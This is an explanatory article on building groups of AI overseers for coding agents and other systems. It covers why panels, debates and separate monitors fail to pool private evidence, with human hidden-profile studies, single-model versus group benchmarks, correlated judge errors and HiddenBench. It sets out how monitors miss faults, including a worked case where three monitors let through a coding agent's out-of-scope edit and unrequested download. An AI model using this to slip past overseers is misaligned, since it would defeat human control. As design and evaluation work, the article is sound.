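# How to Design Groups of AI Overseers That Pool What Each Member Knows

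## What private information is and why groups fail to pool it

Multi-model oversight means using several AI models to check the work of another AI system. That system may be a chatbot, a program that screens loan applications, or a coding agent, which is a model that writes and runs software over many steps with little human help. The models or people who check it are its overseers, and they look for mistakes, ignored instructions and deliberate harm. A developer who uses several overseers instead of one usually hopes either that their separate errors will cancel out or that the group will know more than any one member. Cancelling errors takes little more than a vote. For the group to know more, its members must pool their information, which means that each shares its own evidence and the group bases its verdict on all of it. In experiments since 1985, groups of people have pooled information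 badly.

Developers arrange their overseers in three main ways. In a panel, the members exchange messages or votes and return one verdict. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, a model or person who reads the arguments and decides. Monitors each watch one stream of the system's activity, such as its commands or its network traffic, and report how suspicious it looks. Monitors that discuss their reports before a verdict also form a panel. Panel members combine the facts themselves, while debaters leave that to the judge and monitors leave it to whatever person, model or formula receives their reports. The protocol, the rules for who sends what to whom and how the group reaches its verdict, therefore does much to determine which facts are combined.

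### Where private information comes from

Shared information is evidence that every member holds before the exchange, and private information is evidence that only one member holds. Some information is private by design. A long job can produce more text than fits in one model's context window, the amount it can take in at once, so the developer splits the record among members. Access rights also divide information, as when only one monitor may open customer files. Differences in tools have the same effect, since a member that can run the code will see a crash that a member limited to reading it can only guess at.

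Private information also arises when every member has access to everything. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons (2005), in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, analysed a hiring exercise in which senior executives each searched a database on four candidates for president of a company division, and then met to rank them. The database was too large to read in the time available, so each executive opened a different selection of items, and only one executive knew some of the facts. The groups still talked more about what all had read than about what one had read, partly because items that were popular among the executives as a whole were more likely both to turn up in several members' searches and to come up in discussion. An item found by one member is often one that most people would pass over. Three copies of one AI model, searching the same repository with the same instructions,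 may well pass over the same files, in which case the group holds less private information than its size suggests.

Having private information is different from having a difference of opinion. Suppose three models read the same log and put the chance of a fault at 5%, 13% and 25%. They disagree about what the evidence means, and exchanging facts won't help because they all have the same ones. Averaging their estimates or taking a majority vote is a sensible response. When members hold different evidence, they can each reason perfectly from what they have, reach the same estimate and still all be wrong.

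### Three monitors and one coding job

For example, three monitors might review a coding agent's finished job. The developer knows from past jobs that the odds of a fault are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. All three monitors read the agent's summary of its work, which looks clean. Clean summaries are three times as common after sound jobs as after faulty ones, so the odds of a fault fall to 1 to 27, or 3.6%.

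Each monitor also has one clue of its own. The first reads the command log and finds a test run that stopped early. The second compares the files before and after the job and finds an edit outside the assigned folder. The third watches downloads and finds a software package that the task did not call for. Each clue is four times as likely to appear after a faulty job as after a sound one, so it multiplies the odds that the job is faulty by 4. The factors for different clues can be multiplied together if we assume that, among faulty jobs and among sound ones, finding one clue does not change the chance of finding another.

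| Evidence in hand | Odds of a fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Past record only | 1 to 9 | 10.0% |
| Record and clean summary | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |
| The same, with one clue | 4 to 27 | 12.9% |
| The same, with two clues | 16 to 27 | 37.2% |
| The same, with all three clues | 64 to 27 | 70.3% |

Each monitor alone reports 12.9%, and each is right to do so. If the developer stops any job whose chance of a fault exceeds 50%, no monitor calls for a stop. A vote comes out three to nil for letting the job through, and the average of the reports is 12.9% as well. A fully informed model, a single model with all the evidence in front of it, would report 70.3%. Two clues out of three are not enough to cross the line. Nor would a rule that escalates cases of disagreement help here, since the monitors do not disagree. (How a developer should combine three such reports is a separate question, and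 it depends on what the reports contain.)

### The hidden profile

Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when the information everyone shares favours a wrong option but the pooled evidence favours the right one. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. With two facts for guilt and one for innocence, each person leans towards guilt, and so does a vote weighted by their confidence. If they pooled their facts, they would have three for innocence and two for guilt.

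The design goes back to Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. University students read descriptions of three candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good attributes, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In one condition, every member read everything. In the other two, each member read all four of A's bad attributes but only two of the good ones, while the rivals' good attributes were easier to see. Together, the four members still had all eight of A's good attributes. One of these two conditions tilted every member towards B. The other split the group between B and C, because the experimenters expected open conflict to draw out more facts.

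| Condition | Good and bad points of A that each member read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 8 good, 4 bad | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Hidden profile, members lean to B | 2 good, 4 bad | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Hidden profile, members split between B and C | 2 good, 4 bad | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Later authors usually quote the result as 83% against 18%. The original paper supports these figures, but the 18% (seven groups out of 38) pools two conditions that did not differ significantly. Conflict did not bring the hoped-for benefit. Where members leaned to B, discussion reinforced that mistaken first impression, and the share who preferred B rose from 61% before the meeting to 75% after it.

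The groups failed even though the experimenters had warned all participants that their colleagues might hold information they lacked. But participants had to hand back their sheets before the discussion and argue from memory, which an AI model with a log in its context window need not do. Stasser and Titus defined the "best" candidate as the one whom most of the available information supported. There was no fact about the right student president that a group could have checked. An overseer's question often does have a checkable answer, which may make pooling easier. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, cite earlier work in which groups relied less on shared information when the task seemed to have a demonstrably correct answer.

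The failure has still held up over 25 years of research. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from that period in a meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The meta-analysis also found a correlation of 0.56 between decision quality and the extent to which a group brought out its private information, as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. For the share of the discussion spent on private information, the correlation was only 0.25. Whether the facts come out at all seems to matter more than how much the group dwells on them. However, a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about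 a third of the variation in decision quality, so some groups must have heard the decisive facts and still decided wrongly.

### Sampling: shared facts have more chances to surface

The simplest explanation needs no bias in anybody's head. Stasser and Titus proposed in 1987 that discussion works like drawing from a pool, and Abele and colleagues set out the logic: a shared fact stays out of the discussion only if every member fails to mention it, whereas a private fact stays out if its one holder does. Let each member who holds a fact mention it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n holders stay silent is (1-p)^n, so the fact surfaces with probability

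1 - (1-p)^n.

If each of three members independently mentions any fact they know with probability p = 0.3, a fact they all share comes up 66% of the time and a private one 30%. Shared facts come up more than twice as often even though each member is equally likely to mention either kind.

Real discussions have come near this pattern. In an experiment that Abele and colleagues describe, groups of six spent 15 minutes discussing the facts before they tried to decide, and mentioned 70% of the shared items and 21% of the private ones. With p = 0.21 and n = 6, the formula predicts 76% for shared items, slightly more than the groups mentioned. The formula also implies that larger groups make the imbalance worse. At p = 0.3, going from three members to six raises the chance of mentioning a shared fact from 66% to 88%, while the chance for a private fact stays at 30%. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony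 predicts effective information processing* cites earlier findings consistent with this, in which larger groups covered more of their shared information but not necessarily more of their private information.

The three monitors mention the clean summary in two exchanges out of three, but all three clues come up in only 2.7% of exchanges (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A reader who sees fewer than three clues stays below 50%. For all three to come up half the time, each monitor would have to mention its own clue about 79% of the time.

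If sampling were the only cause, however, longer discussions would solve the problem. Members who dislike repeating themselves would run out of shared facts first and have only private ones left to mention. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite several experiments in which private facts did come up more often as the discussion went on. Something must usually stop groups before they reach the private facts.

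### Bargaining: the group trades preferences and stops

A second explanation is that agreement stops members from pooling what they know. Gigone and Hastie argued in 1993 that members use a discussion largely to negotiate between the preferences they arrived with, and treat the facts as secondary. Once everyone favours the same option, they have little reason to go on exchanging evidence. In a hidden profile, nearly everyone starts out preferring a wrong option, so the group agrees on one early. The monitors are an extreme case. If they begin by comparing verdicts, they find that all three reported 12.9%, and they stop before discussing any logs.

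The 1985 data fit this account well. In 52 of the 56 groups, the chosen candidate had at least as much support before the discussion as any other. All seven hidden-profile groups that chose A, the better candidate, had at least two members who already liked A. Their choice owed more to this initial support than to exchanging facts. The pattern cannot by itself prove that members bargained, though, because groups would reach the same decisions if members mentioned only facts in favour of their own candidate.

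A common starting point can also change how much people listen to one another. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose first answers were further from the evidence on average, all in the same direction, earned less and made larger errors in each of three experimental conditions. Members of those groups also gave more weight to their peers' answers when they revised their own, so the shared mistake did further damage at that stage. A clean-looking summary that all three monitors read first could bias their first answers in the same direction.

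### First preferences colour new facts

Forcing every fact into the open may not solve the problem, because the exchange, which both accounts so far blame, is not the only source of error. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had participants work alone. They read partial information about a hiring decision, then a written discussion in which the members exchanged every fact. Most of those whose first information had been misleading still missed the right candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better evidence than facts that contradicted it. Psychologists call this the individual preference effect. It can happen without wilful blindness, since people may accept a fact that fits what they believe but check a conflicting one more closely and so find more flaws in it.

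Even a written discussion includes some group influences, such as other members confirming a shared fact. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, removed these influences in two experiments. In the first, some participants began with information that favoured candidate C, while the other members in the written discussion confirmed facts that favoured B. The full evidence favoured A. If confirmation by others were the main cause of people's choices, these participants should have moved to B. Instead, 58% stayed with C. Among participants who initially chose B, which the group's facts supported, the same proportion stayed with B.

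The second experiment replaced the discussion with three lists of facts. Some participants read one list, named a preference, and then received the other two. Of these, 25% chose the right candidate. Others received the same three lists together and named no preference until the end, and 78% chose correctly. A further group read one consolidated list without repetitions, and 87% chose correctly, which was not significantly more than the 78%. Of 15 real three-person groups that had to reach a decision through discussion, one chose the right candidate.

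To estimate how much of the groups' failure this explains, Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25% figure to calculate how often groups of three such people would be right after a perfect exchange of information. Under majority rule, at least two of the three must be right, which happens 16% of the time. If a single correct member could always persuade the others, the figure would be 58%, which still leaves about four groups in ten with the wrong answer. Each individual condition had only 15 to 18 participants, but the gap between 25% and 78% is too large to put down to chance. Labelling may explain part of the gap, because the people who named an early preference had received a first list labelled as their own, and people tend to think better of information they regard as theirs.

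Being in the majority may strengthen members' bias toward information that supports their own preference. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, found a stronger bias among majority members, but only when they judged private facts. Repetition also makes pooling harder. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that people fail to discount repeated facts, even when the repetitions add no new information.

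A little bias is enough to let the coding job through even after every clue has been shared. Suppose the first monitor has reported 12.9% and now receives the other two clues in full. Each should multiply the odds by 4. If the monitor finds a reason to doubt each clue and multiplies by 2 instead, the odds end at 16 to 27, or 37.2%, and the job still goes through.

### Which causes could apply to language models

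All the evidence above on causes comes from studies of people. Experiments since 2025 have found that groups of language models also fail at hidden profiles, but they may do so for different reasons.

Sampling should apply whenever a member must choose what to report. A monitor that condenses 50,000 lines of log into a paragraph leaves out nearly everything, even if it forgets nothing. However, the formula assumes that members choose independently, and copies of one model may not. If three copies always pick the same things, they all omit any shared fact that one omits, and its chance of surfacing falls from 66% to 30%. Shared facts then lose their advantage, but private clues are no more likely to surface. A designer can also raise p directly by requiring each member to list its findings in full, a rule few human committees could follow. At p = 1, every fact surfaces, however many members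 hold it.

Bargaining probably depends more on the protocol than on the model. Human members have reputations to protect, and *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that people rate one another as more capable when they mention what everyone already knows. Language models have no careers to protect, but a protocol that opens with a vote and requires a unanimous verdict focuses the discussion on preferences. A model whose training rewarded agreeable answers may then give in to the stated majority for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

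The individual preference effect is perhaps the most worrying of the three, because the usual way of running a panel reproduces the conditions for it. A member writes a provisional verdict, which is still in its context window when the other members' facts arrive. Participants in this position were right 25% of the time, compared with 78% for those who received all the evidence at once with no earlier verdict. A developer can reproduce the second condition by giving all the evidence to a new instance of the same model that can't see the earlier verdict. Language models may not show a gap of that size, or any gap, but a developer can easily check by running the same model both ways on the same evidence.

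## Choosing between one fully informed model and a group

A designer can avoid the pooling problem by giving all the evidence to one model. Such a model would have stopped the coding job that the three monitors let through. The first decision is whether to use a group. Theory and most experiments favour the single model if it can hold all the evidence and use it well.

### The data processing argument

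Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the theoretical case with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Call the right answer Y, the full evidence C, and the messages that members write from that evidence M. The members learn about Y only through C, so their messages cannot carry more information about Y than C does:

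I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The same reasoning applies to errors. Suppose a group turns its messages into a verdict using a rule that is wrong 10% of the time. A single model that holds C could write the same messages, apply the same rule, and also be wrong 10% of the time, and it may have a better method available. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M. The group can match the single model's lowest error rate if its messages preserve everything relevant.

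This result describes the best possible reader of C, and a real model may do worse. The argument also requires the single model to have everything the members have. If one member has a tool that the single model lacks, what that member finds with it is evidence from outside C, and the inequality no longer applies. If the access rules allow it, giving the single model the same tool makes the inequality apply again.

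Perfect use of context is a harder condition to meet. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one model a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and told another which entry mattered. When a final reader, Qwen3.5-27B, received the whole table in a compressed code, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When the second model first asked for the entry it needed and the first model sent only that entry, the reader got all 25 right. The reader did worse with the whole table because it had to find the entry itself.

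The last condition is an equal thinking budget, which means that the group and the single model may write the same total amount of reasoning before they answer. Three members who each write 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning use 3,000 in total, and the group may win simply because it wrote more reasoning than the single model. The single model can often catch up with the same allowance. Chu and Shen's reader answered all 25 table cases correctly once they raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768.

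### Comparisons at equal cost

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. They compared one model with five kinds of group, using Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their sequential groups, a planner broke the question into steps, workers took one step each and passed on their results, and a last model assembled the answer. In their debate groups, two models answered separately and criticised each other before a final model call chose the answer. They did not divide evidence among the members.

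| Thinking tokens allowed in total | One model | Sequential group | Debate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are average accuracies over the four models and both question sets. Groups led on average only at 100 tokens, which is too few for a useful chain of reasoning. Nearly half of the sequential group's lead at 100 tokens came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one question set. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting doesn't strictly limit its reasoning, so several calls can produce more reasoning than one call under the same nominal limit.

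The averages also hide some cases where groups did better at large budgets. With 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.0% of the harder set correctly as a debate group and 41.9% alone, although the single model scored 45.5% when prompted to analyse the question more fully. DeepSeek did worse as a debate group (35.7%) than alone (41.9%). One model is a sensible default on this evidence, but a designer who has the resources to test both options should do so.

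The two arrangements also made different mistakes. On the harder set with 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 124 questions that the sequential group missed, and the group was right on 72 that the single model missed. The group examined about twice as many people, places and other candidates. It sometimes found an answer the single model never considered, but in 23 of its 124 losses it mentioned the right answer in its reasoning and then dropped it before the end. An overseer that searches widely could still be useful if a person checks everything it finds, not only its verdict.

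Many published results make groups look better than this because they compare several attempts by a group with one attempt by a single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies with this problem in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five models 71.5%. A plain vote over five separate answers, with no discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate's lead over a single answer is not evidence that discussion helped. Across 474 comparisons in which the single model also got several attempts or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not beat the single model in 74% of cases.

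The review is weaker support for the single model than its size suggests. Six of its nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the nine are not a fair sample of the literature. Only 114 of the comparisons matched a budget or other resource, and the average gap in those was 1.2 points. Tran and Kiela supplied 96 of the 114, so the evidence under strict matching is largely that one experiment counted again.

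*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on a different kind of task, household chores in a text-based simulation. A 7-billion-parameter model worked either alone or as a team of planner, executor and critic. An automatic search tuned the prompts for each arrangement under the same total number of model calls. The team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single model 75.4%, a difference well within chance, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. The team members had different roles but the same evidence, and a model this small may not be a useful critic of its own work.

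These experiments leave out the case where pooling matters most, in which each member knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested that case separately with a hidden profile. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each read four shared criteria that favoured a decoy and two of six further criteria that favoured the right option. After debating, the five chose the right option 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. One copy with all the evidence chose it 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604.

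Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and better models may pool more information. Still, groups also trail fully informed models on HiddenBench, a collection of hidden-profile tasks for language models. *Consilience* (2026) does, however, describe a controller that chooses the next speaker to draw out unshared evidence. Splitting evidence that could be merged creates a problem that the group may fail to solve. If the evidence can't be merged, the 92.5% is unattainable, and a fairer comparison is with five members who vote without talking. They reached 7.7%, so discussion did help a little.

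### Long records: the cost of reading against the cost of handing over

Giving one model the whole record becomes less attractive as the record grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a job as a chain of steps and compares two kinds of loss. A single model keeps everything it has read in its context, and its error rate rises as that context grows (the attention tax). Each member of a group starts with a fresh context, but information gets lost in the note that one member leaves for the next (the handoff tax). The paper measures both by the negative logarithm of the success probability, so that losses from different steps add up. For small error rates, the loss is nearly equal to the error rate.

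Their example is a model that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handover note takes 300. They assume a loss per transaction of 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in context, and another 0.02 for every handover. The error rate is then about 1% on the first transaction and about 5% on the twenty-second, when there are 9,800 tokens in context.

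If a new member takes over after every transaction, the group wins once the number of transactions L satisfies

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk),

where h is the handoff tax, λ the extra loss per token, s the length of the note and k the tokens added per transaction. With these numbers the right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so one model is better for up to 21 transactions and the group from 22 onwards.

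Less frequent handovers do better. Suppose a second member takes over after five transactions. It starts with 1,300 tokens in context where the single model would have 3,000, which saves 0.0085 on each transaction. Three transactions save 0.0255, more than the handover's 0.02, so the group is ahead by the eighth. Under these assumptions, the best interval between handovers is roughly the square root of 2h/(λk), here about four and a half transactions. But if the error rate does not rise with load, every handover only adds loss, and the single model never falls behind. If the error rate rises and then levels off, a group can win only when a fresh member avoids more total loss over its run than one handover adds.

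Anchan and Sen then measured both taxes for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Its error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with over 36,000. They predicted from these measurements that a group that hands over every five transactions would start to outperform one model at about 10 transactions. They ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three longer lengths.

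| Transactions | One model, final balance right | Group, final balance right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The group outperformed the single model each time, as predicted, though no run tested the crossover. At 20 transactions, the group also wrote about twice as much text, mostly handover notes, so the comparison did not strictly control for the amount of text. At 100 transactions, both wrote nearly the same amount.

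The ledger task does divide the evidence, because each member sees only its own five transactions and the notes. To catch a fault that depends on both an early transaction and a late one, the group has to pass the early fact along in its notes, which is a small pooling problem. But the members were all the same model, so a single model that cleared its context every five transactions and left itself a note would count as a group in these calculations. A designer whose only problem is length needs fresh contexts and good notes, but doesn't need a discussion among overseers.

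How quickly performance falls as the context grows depends on the task as well as the model. In a pilot on arithmetic problems, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the question. The model's arithmetic hardly changed, but in 25.5% of cases, up from none, it left out the answer line its instructions required. An overseer with a long log might likewise reason well but lose track of the rule it should enforce. Tran and Kiela found that corrupted text could matter more than irrelevant text. A sequential group beat the single model when they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, but the single model stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

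The most striking gain for a group on a long task has two proposed explanations. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 had to process investors' transactions scattered in long price tables. It scored 57.0 with repeated attempts and a vote, and 96.5 when experts had divided the work by investor. Anchan and Sen attribute the gain to fresh contexts, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes it to tools that only the group had. The same division raised the weaker GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, so splitting the work does little for a model that cannot do the individual parts.

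### What extra members add when all see the same evidence

Members who read the same evidence have no facts to tell one another, but their errors may still cancel out. How far they do so depends on r, the correlation between members' errors, which is 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Averaging n equally noisy judgements divides the variance by n when r is 0. When r is positive, it divides the variance only by

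n / (1 + (n−1)r),

so this is the number of independent members that the group is worth. Five members at r = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. However many more the designer adds, the group never passes 1/r, here about 1.7.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure can't be used as r in the formula because it only measures agreement when both models are wrong. Studies from 2026 give usable values of r.

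| Source | Members | Average r | Worth in independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

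Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent votes. Some of the correlation between the judges' errors may come from the answer key, because every model can be marked wrong at once on an item where the human majority view is debatable.

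Using several companies' models does not guarantee variety. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, and found about the same correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). A frontier model and an open-weight model correlated at only 0.07. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to validate product labels, the correlation was higher within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34). A designer should measure the correlation on the overseers' own task, because it cannot be predicted from which companies made the models.

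A group with more independent votes can still be less accurate. On one test, Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent members and the three frontier models to only 1.4, yet the frontier models' majority was right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel's 91.5%. The mixed panel's weaker members added independence but also made more errors. On a second test, about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the frontier models 68.0%.

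A vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member. Kohli's best judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same on legal questions, where a 15-model majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 answers to a multiple-choice question will often include the right one by luck. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel beat every individual judge. A designer needs a set of cases with known answers to identify the best member, and without one, a panel gives some protection against choosing a weak member.

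Overseers can also share errors with the system they check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A model from the same family as a coding agent is therefore a poor choice to oversee it, and a panel drawn entirely from that family makes the problem worse.

### A test for the designer

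The choice between one fully informed model and a group depends on whether the access rules allow one model to see all the evidence, whether that evidence fits in a context the model can actually use, and whether safety requires that no single model's failure can decide the verdict.

When access is restricted, the designer should ask what information may be passed on, as well as who may read the source. For example, a monitor with sole access to customer files may still be allowed to report that the agent copied one, and the main overseer can then use that fact without opening the file. A model's advertised context window is a poor guide to how much context it can use. The designer can get a better estimate by planting known faults at different places in old records, lengthening the records, and finding the length at which the model begins to miss them. That length is the limit of the usable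 context, and it will differ between models and kinds of fault.

The second question matters because a fully informed model is a single point of failure. If it can't detect one kind of fault, nothing else in the system will catch that fault. Splitting the evidence among monitors does not fix this. If only one monitor reads the command log and it misses a clue there, the whole group misses that clue, so three monitors with separate streams have three such points of failure. Having more than one overseer read the same evidence guards against this.

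How much protection a second overseer adds again depends on r, the correlation between the overseers' errors. Suppose two fully informed overseers each miss 10% of faulty jobs, and either can stop a job. The share of faulty jobs that both miss is p² + rp(1−p), where p is the 10% miss rate. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of faulty jobs. At r = 0.56, the correlation among Hossain and colleagues' three frontier models, both miss 6%, and at r = 0.07 both miss 1.6%. The second overseer also adds false alarms, since either one can stop a sound job.

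| | One model's failure may decide | No single failure may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence can be merged | One fully informed model | Two or more fully informed models with weakly correlated errors, each able to stop the job |
| Evidence must stay apart | Members that each hold a part and pool what they find | The same, with at least two members on each part and at least two readers of the pooled facts |

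For the coding job, the summary, command log, file changes and download record will often fit within one model's usable context. If the rules let one model open all four, the designer should give them all to a single monitor, and add a second monitor that also reads all four where missing a fault would be serious. If the job has run for weeks, or the download record also covers other customers, the monitors have to stay separate, and the verdict depends on how well they pool what each one finds.

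## Testing whether a group pools its evidence

A developer whose monitors must stay separate can measure how well they pool evidence before relying on them. The basic test uses cases with known answers and compares the members' accuracy, before and after they exchange information, with that of a model given all the information. If the group pools well, its members' accuracy after the exchange will be close to that model's. The comparison can still mislead, because a group may reach the right verdict without pooling, and a simple shortcut can be enough to pass some sets of test cases.

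### Building the test

The writer of a hidden-profile task decides who sees each fact and whether it counts for or against an option, as *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes. For the three monitors, a developer could copy old coding jobs that turned out well, plant a fault in each copy, and list the traces it leaves in the command log, the changed files and the download record. Each monitor then gets the clean summary and one of the traces.

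Each monitor first gives a verdict alone. The monitors then exchange messages under the protocol that the developer plans to use, and give their verdicts again. Separately, another copy of the model reads everything. It needs the same total reasoning allowance as the group, or the comparison will confuse pooling with extra thinking. A convenient summary is the share of the gap that the exchange closes:

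(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (fully informed accuracy − accuracy before).

A group that matches the fully informed model scores 1, and a group that gains nothing from talking scores 0. The score means little when a member alone does almost as well as the fully informed model, so the cases must be hard for a member alone and easy for a model with all the facts.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a right answer. If two of four members end up right, the group scores 50% when the developer counts members but fails when the score depends on a majority verdict. An oversight panel returns one verdict, so that verdict should decide the score. Counting members still shows how close a failed group came.

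The fully informed model's score is a reference point, but a group can exceed it. On a set of travel-planning tasks in *Consilience*, groups in plain discussion chose correctly 49.8% of the time, while models that received all the evidence at once did so 36.6% of the time. Those models probably overlooked relevant facts in the longer text. When a group beats its fully informed model, the developer learns something about how well that model reads, but still doesn't know how much of its evidence the group pooled.

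### HiddenBench

The most widely used test of this kind for language models is HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026). Li and colleagues designed three of the tasks by hand, adapted five from experiments on people, and kept 57 of another 200 that GPT-4.1 wrote. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 members, answering before any discussion, were right at least 80% of the time when they held all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they held only their own share. The first condition removed tasks that were too hard even with full information, and the second removed tasks that needed no pooling.

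In one of the handmade tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate before the rain returns.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four | A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies |
| All four | A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill; a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school there lacks privacy |
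| Leader 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Leader 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Leader 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Leader 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck |

The right answer is North Hill, which looks the least attractive on the shared facts. The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. The facts in each pair are complements: each is worth more once the other is known. Leader 4 has no reason to connect the fire with the tunnel and could easily think the fire not worth mentioning. A rule that members should share whatever seems important to them would therefore not reliably get Leader 4 to mention it.

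Li and colleagues did not tell members that others held different facts, and they asked for messages of only one or two sentences. Both choices make pooling harder than it has to be for overseers. A developer can tell overseers that others hold different facts and let them write longer messages.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, members were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for fully informed models. Results varied widely between models. Discussion raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 45.4 percentage points and left GPT-5 Nano's almost unchanged. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ended 75 points below its fully informed score. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when fully informed reliably predicted how well its groups did, so a developer can't rely on the usual single-model rankings to choose panel members.

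The next table shows the share of members who were right. The people and GPT-4.1 did only the three handmade tasks, while the other models did all 65 tasks. The DeepSeek figures come from *Consilience*.

| Members | Before discussion | After discussion | Fully informed | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |
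| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.5% | 39.5% | 88.1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.8% | 47.4% | 93.3% | 41% |

GPT-4.1 outperformed the people when it had all the facts, but did worse than they did when working in groups. We would expect this if the difficulty is in sharing information rather than in reasoning.

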